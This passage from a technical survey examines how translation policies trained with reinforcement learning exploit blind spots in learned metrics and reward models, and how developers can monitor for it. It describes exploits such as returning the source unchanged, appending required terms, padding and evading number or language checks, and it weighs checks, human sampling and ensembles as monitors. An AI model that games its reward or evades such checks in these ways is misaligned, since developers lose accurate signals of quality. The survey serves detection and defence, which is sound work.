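| CometKiwi | 54.9 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 14.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Remedy-R, 7 billion parameters | 0.8 | 90.4 | 33.2 | 2.0 |
| Remedy-R, 14 billion parameters | 0.0 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Remedy-R, 32 billion parameters | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The largest version fixes all four failures, but the smallest gives copied text 90 points, so a policy trained on it could learn to return the source unchanged. All three versions had the same kind of training, and GPT-4 did well with only a prompt, so pairwise training probably didn't solve the problem. Larger models help, and the instructions may too, since they list untranslated text as an error and, unlike MetricX's input, name the requested language.

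However, these are gross failures, and the test doesn't show how much Remedy-R deducts for a wrong date. Tan and colleagues also used its analyses to revise translations and did not train a policy on its scores.

### For and against the analogy

Some translation metrics and chat reward models start from the same language model. ReMedy and one of the Skywork reward models, for example, both start from Gemma 2. Metrics and reward models also both learn from the judgments of people, who can overlook a wrong detail in fluent text. Two chat answers usually differ in length, style and content, so a single wrong fact will seldom decide which one a rater prefers. Training on these preferences is therefore unlikely to teach a reward model a large penalty for wrong facts, just as COMET learned only a small penalty for wrong numbers.

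The strongest reason to doubt that general-purpose reward models share these blind spots is that a chat answer usually has no source text. A translation metric can detect that "1980" is wrong by comparing it with "1970" in the source, but a reward model can reject the claim that Schrödinger's cat is about entanglement only if it has learned otherwise. Chat reward models could therefore be worse than translation metrics at catching factual errors, unless they are large enough to have learned the facts.

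An LLM judge's own knowledge can also cause errors. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers given to LLM judges with wrong ones, such as an actor's name as the answer to who Mowgli's main enemy is. The judges often followed their own knowledge instead of the reference, and accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points in some settings. This may be sensible in chat, but it could be harmful in translation, because a faithful translation of a false statement has to remain false. Translation metrics tend to make the opposite mistake and rely too much on a bad reference.

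Open-ended tasks also change what counts as an exploit. Padding is harder to rule out in chat than in translation, where an output three times as long as its source is almost certainly wrong. Tripling the length of a chat answer may make it more helpful, so there are good reasons for raters and rubrics to reward some extra content. Output in the wrong language, however, should be a smaller problem for an LLM judge that is given the user's request.

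Larger scorers only partly weaken the analogy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. The strong judge also couldn't make up for a rubric with little guidance on what to avoid.

There is some direct evidence that benchmark results predict training outcomes. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 between accuracy on RM-Bench and the trained policies' performance on other tasks, although it was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$). Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predict the results of best-of-$n$ selection well. A high score did not guarantee good results from reinforcement learning, which could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. Both studies relate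 overall accuracy to overall performance. To show that a particular blind spot carries over to the policy, someone would have to measure a reward model's penalty for, say, swapped names, and then count swapped names in the policy's answers before and after training.

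## Detecting each failure during optimization

A developer can use an automatic check as a monitor, which records how often an error occurs without affecting training, or add it to the reward, as Liu and colleagues did with language identification and word alignment. Once the check is part of the reward, it is no longer independent evidence.

Suppose 5% of a policy's translations contain a certain error, and a check flags 4% and misses the other 1%. If the developer penalizes every flagged translation heavily enough, the flagged share falls to zero. The missed errors remain, and if the metric rewards them, they will become more common while the flagged share stays at zero. Penalties can still be worth adding, since they rescued several of He and colleagues' training runs, but the developer then needs another way to measure the same failure.

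A check's accuracy depends on the share of errors it catches and the share of good translations it wrongly flags. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) recommends plotting one against the other at every threshold, and notes that researchers seldom do this in full for quality estimation. Published tests often report only one of these rates.

### Wrong numbers

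The simplest check is Amrhein and Sennrich's number matching. It wrongly flagged about 3% of all numbers, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" and "fifteen" for "15". If 1% of a policy's numbers are wrong, three out of four flags will be false alarms.

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) reduced false alarms by listing acceptable conversions. Its number detector strips separators from each source number, generates other valid forms, such as different time and date formats, and flags the translation only if none of them appears. The researchers developed each detector by reading what it flagged. For physical units, 72 of the first 100 flagged translations contained real errors. Many false alarms came from idioms such as "missed by a mile". Restricting the detector to units that follow a number raised the figure to 94, and correcting the list of accepted translations raised it to 100. The trade-off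 is that these detectors miss many errors. Some flags also remain debatable, such as one for a German translation that turned "throughout 2020" into "all year".

A check for number errors must convert large units between languages. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found error rates as high as 20% for units such as "million" and "billion" in translation between Chinese and English. The Chinese unit *yi* means 100 million, so "3 yi" is 300 million. A check that compares only digits would flag the correct "300 million" and accept the incorrect "3 billion".

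A policy can pass any of these checks by keeping every number but attaching some to the wrong things, for example by turning a rise from 3% to 5% into a fall from 5% to 3%. It can also trigger false alarms by starting to spell out numbers, so a developer who sees more flags should read some of the flagged outputs before concluding that accuracy has fallen.

### Wrong names

Comparing names with those in a human reference is even less precise. A second professional translation scored an F1 of only 74 to 78 in Amrhein and Sennrich's test, so this check can detect only a large rise in errors.

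Checking names against a list of accepted versions works better. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) introduced M-ETA, which gives a translation credit for a name if it contains any accepted version. According to *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), M-ETA caught 88.7% of the English-to-Korean translations in which people had found name errors. This figure doesn't measure false alarms, which occur when a translation uses a valid spelling that is missing from the list.

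Without a list, a program can convert names to the target script and look for a match. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested five ways of converting Hindi and Marathi names to Latin letters. These methods produced the established spelling for 0.8% to 4.5% of names, so requiring an exact match would flag nearly all correct names. On average, about a third of the letters had to change to match the established spelling. A check that tolerated such differences would also accept "Tebboene" for "Tebboune", a real error in which one letter in eight is wrong.

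A policy can also satisfy a name list without translating well. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (Bae, Kil and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that appended the required terms to its output. A check for the presence of those terms can't detect this.

A check can miss a system's errors when both rely on the same list, as an experiment in translating a historical court diary showed. Language models were given a list of Korean names to use in their translations. One entry wrongly gave the surname Sim as "Chim", which is how the same character is read when it means "to sink". A model that copied the mistake got full credit from a check based on the same list. Qwen3-8B scored 0.944 against that list but 0.765 against names marked by experts. On the expert-marked names missing from the list, it scored 0.348, about the same as the 0.342 it scored without any list.

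The list was still useful, since its versions matched the human translation for 97.8% of the names that experts had also marked. But the score of 0.944 mostly measured copying. A developer who rewards correct names should therefore keep some names out of the reward and monitor only those.

### Reversed statements

To detect a lost or added "not", a developer can use natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, averaged the probability of implication in both directions:

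$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(x \Rightarrow y) + P(y \Rightarrow x)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the translation and $x$ is the reference or, with a multilingual model, the source. They tested whether this score ranks a correct paraphrase of the reference above a near copy with an error, such as "Emerging economies won't remain weak" when the reference has "will remain weak". The accuracy figures cover nine kinds of meaning errors, and the correlations are with human ratings of ordinary translations.

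| Scorer | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy from source | Correlation with reference | Correlation from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 67.0% | 74.5% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| NLI, RoBERTa models | 92.1% | 75.8% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| NLI, DeBERTa models | 92.3% | 85.8% | 0.44 | 0.15 |

When given a reference, NLI correctly ranked more than 90% of the pairs with negation, number or name errors. It did little better than chance on most fluency errors, and its low correlations make it a poor measure of overall quality. It is more useful for monitoring contradictions, provided the developer first measures how many good translations it flags, since pair accuracy doesn't show this.

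A model can predictably exploit an NLI reward by saying less. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write summaries that an NLI model judged consistent with the source. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a text that claims less is easier to support. In translation, checking entailment in both directions makes this exploit harder, because the source still entails a translation that omits a clause, but that translation doesn't entail the whole source.

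### Added and missing content

Questions about the source can reveal what a translation has lost or changed. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model extracts facts from an English source, and an NLI model discards any that the source doesn't support.
2. Llama 3 70B writes questions about the remaining facts, about three per sentence.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama 3 answers every question twice, once from the source and once from this back-translation.
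4. The score is the average overlap between the two sets of answers.

On planted errors, the average score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings. The gap was much smaller on real medical translations, where the average was 0.736 for translations without a significant error and 0.688 for those with a critical one. If a tenth of a policy's translations moved from the first of these medical groups to the second, the overall average would fall by only about 0.005. The average is therefore a weak signal of critical errors, but a pair of conflicting answers can show a human reader where to look.

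Ki and colleagues also simulated users deciding whether to accept a translation. Decisions based on AskQE were right 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET. This advantage may mean little, because a rule that rejected a translation only after about five conflicting answers was right 74.19% of the time. Each sentence had only three or four questions, so this rule must have accepted most translations.

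The questions come from the source, so an invented detail goes undetected unless it changes an answer. Asking questions about the back-translation and answering them from the source should catch more additions. A policy could also easily exploit back-translation by returning the English source unchanged, which would probably get a perfect score because there would be nothing to translate back.

*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) extends question-based evaluation to whole paragraphs. The method matches and often beats leading metrics, but it depends on how well the language model understands both languages. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) shows the questions and answers to people who can't read the translation.

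Counting unmatched words takes less compute. Raunak and colleagues flag a translation when too many content words lack a counterpart, relative to the length of the source. But Liu and colleagues found that a policy can satisfy word matching by leaving words untranslated.

### Wrong or mixed language

A language identification program usually assigns one language to a whole text. This catches a Russian answer to a Ukrainian request, but four Russian words in a 40-word Ukrainian translation will seldom change the result. Running the program on each sentence, and then on overlapping stretches of perhaps ten words, gives the share of the text in the wrong language.

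Shorter stretches of text cause more false alarms, especially with names, quotations and closely related languages. Even on whole documents, about 6% of the flags in Kanojia and colleagues' experiment were false alarms, and the number of failures the program missed is unknown. A policy could also avoid being flagged by writing foreign words in the target script, such as English words in Cyrillic letters, which only a reader or a check against a dictionary would catch.

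### The same output for different sources

Repeated outputs are the easiest failure to detect. The hotel review made up 23% of the English-to-German test output from Yan and colleagues' model, so a random sample of 20 translations would have had a 96% chance of containing it at least twice. Raunak and colleagues' hallucination detector also looks for repeated outputs. In one case, a commercial system translated a fragment about a sports team as two German section headings from an encyclopedia.

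False alarms come mostly from short sources, because many different greetings have the same correct translation. Checking only sources of more than ten words removes most of these false alarms. Requiring outputs to match exactly is too strict, since many of the hotel reviews differed from the main version by one capital letter. It would also miss a universal suffix attached to otherwise different translations. Counting the most common long word sequences across all outputs, and comparing the counts with those for human translations, should catch both cases.

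### How many outputs people must read

All of these checks look for a failure that someone has already named. People who read the outputs can notice others. If a serious error occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one with 95% probability when

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \geq 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}.$$

For a 1% error, $n$ is 299, and for a 0.1% error it is 2,995. If raters recognize the error only 80% of the time, the first figure rises to 373. Showing that an error has become more common takes far more outputs than seeing it once. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, raters would have to read about 2,300 outputs from before training and as many from after.

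Many errors are rarer than that. Raunak and colleagues' seven detectors checked 100,000 English-to-German translations from each of three systems and flagged 318 from Google's, 54 from Amazon's and 25 from Microsoft's. At Microsoft's rate, raters would need to read about 12,000 translations to have a 95% chance of seeing one flagged error.

Reading the outputs with the highest rewards is a much faster way to find an exploit than reading a random sample. Suppose a policy produces eight translations for each of 10,000 sources, and one translation in 10,000 contains an exploit that the metric scores above everything else. A random sample of 299 would have about a 3% chance of including one. The top 50 would include all eight. The developer should rank outputs by how far they beat other translations of the same source, since some sources are easy and get high scores without an exploit. The top-ranked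 outputs can't be used to estimate how common the exploit is, so they complement the random sample.

### Planting errors in the policy's own output

A challenge set tests a metric on other systems' translations. To check whether the metric still penalizes errors in the policy's current style, a developer can take policy outputs that people have confirmed as correct, change a number or remove a "not", and score both versions. By the earlier formula, $\Phi(-d/s)$, an average penalty of $d = 0.03$ and a spread of $s = 0.1$ between samples would let the damaged version outscore a correct sample of otherwise equal quality 38% of the time. If $d$ falls to 0.01 later in training while $s$ stays the same, that share rises to 46%, and the reward barely discourages the error.

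A few people can repeat this test at every checkpoint. It can give a false alarm when the planted change is acceptable, for instance when a removed detail was redundant. It also covers only the errors that someone thinks to plant.

### Scores that ignore the source

A reward can rise because translations look better, whether or not they match the source. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) measured how well appearance alone predicts human ratings by training "sentinel" metrics that each take only the source, only the translation or only the reference. At WMT 2023, the translation-only sentinel had an average correlation of 0.626 with human ratings, slightly above COMET's 0.622. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranks the same kind of sentinel between 6th and 16th at WMT 2024, depending on the statistic.

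The source-only sentinel can't judge a translation because its only input is the source text. Yet for Chinese to English, its scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 with those of four leading versions of xCOMET and MetricX. Those four metrics correlated less with human ratings, at 0.63 to 0.65. Some of the correlation with the sentinel is legitimate, because hard sources tend to have worse translations. But xCOMET almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although human raters judged many of them perfect or nearly perfect.

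The translation-only sentinel is more useful during optimization because GRPO compares translations of the same source, and the source-only sentinel gives them all the same score. If the reward and the translation-only sentinel's score rise together while the checks on meaning don't improve, the policy may be learning to sound better without improving its translations. However, a real improvement in fluency would also raise the sentinel's score. Perrella and colleagues designed sentinels to test how researchers evaluate metrics, so nobody has measured their accuracy as monitors.

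A simpler test needs no extra metric. The developer scores each output against its own source (and reference, if the metric uses one), then against those of an unrelated sentence. If the gap between the two scores shrinks during training, the reward is becoming less dependent on what the policy had to translate. For the hotel review, the gap would have been close to zero. The test would miss a universal suffix on a correct translation or a translation into the wrong language, because the gap would stay large in both cases.

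### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but pairs with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 outputs was best more than half the time. The reward models disagreed more as a policy trained on one of them.

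Combining reward models improved the selection of summaries. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries, a single model's choices beat the original policy's output in 85.3% of comparisons, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining.

However, ensembles did not prevent exploits that all their members rewarded. In chat, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries from models trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more from the source.

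A simple model shows why disagreement gave no warning. Let the score from member $m$ be

$$R_m = V + B + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $V$ is true quality, $B$ an error that all members share, and $\varepsilon_m$ an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $M$ members reduces the variance of the independent part to $\sigma^2/M$ but leaves $B$ unchanged. The spread between members depends only on $\varepsilon_m$, so it can be small while $B$ is large. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens when a policy moves far from the training data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

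Kanojia and colleagues had the same problem when MetricX-24 and CometKiwi both favored translations in the wrong language. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that need less compute, including several scoring heads on one shared network. These should be less useful as a warning, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that members with the same pretraining share more mistakes. For translation, a more varied ensemble might include an overlap metric, a sentence encoder such as LaBSE and an LLM judge, though Pombal and colleagues found that even metrics outside the reward can have inflated scores.

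### An example of a monitoring plan

Suppose a developer trains a policy to translate from English to Ukrainian, with MetricX and a whole-text language check in the reward. At each of 20 checkpoints, the policy translates 5,000 sentences held out from training. The starting rates in this plan are invented.

| Check | Outputs | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Number matching | 2,000 with numbers | flagged share rises from 4% to 5.3% |
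| Contradiction by NLI | 2,000 | flagged share rises from 2% to 3% |
| Language of short stretches | 5,000 | flags rise from 10 to 20 |
| Near-identical outputs | 5,000 | two unrelated long sources share one |
| Planted errors | 500 per kind | $d/s$ falls by a quarter |
| Human reading, highest rewards | 50 | the same odd pattern appears three times |
| Human reading, random | 299 | a new kind of serious error appears |

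The first three thresholds are about three standard errors above the starting rate. Across 20 checkpoints, there is still roughly a 15% chance of at least one false alarm from these three checks, so the developer should repeat the check on new sentences before stopping the run.

At two minutes per translation, reading the top 50 takes less than two hours, so the developer can do it at every checkpoint. Reading the random sample takes about ten hours, so the developer might do that only before training, after any confirmed alarm and before release. Checkpoints also have to be close together, because wrong-language outputs rose from 0.6% to 34% in two rounds in the earlier example of compounding under RAFT.

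If an alarm is real, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and add a penalty for the failure. If the penalty uses the number matcher, wrong numbers will need a new monitor, such as human error counts on a fixed set of sentences. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags also optimizes somewhat against the monitor, much like picking the best of 20 samples, so the final random sample should come from sentences that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.
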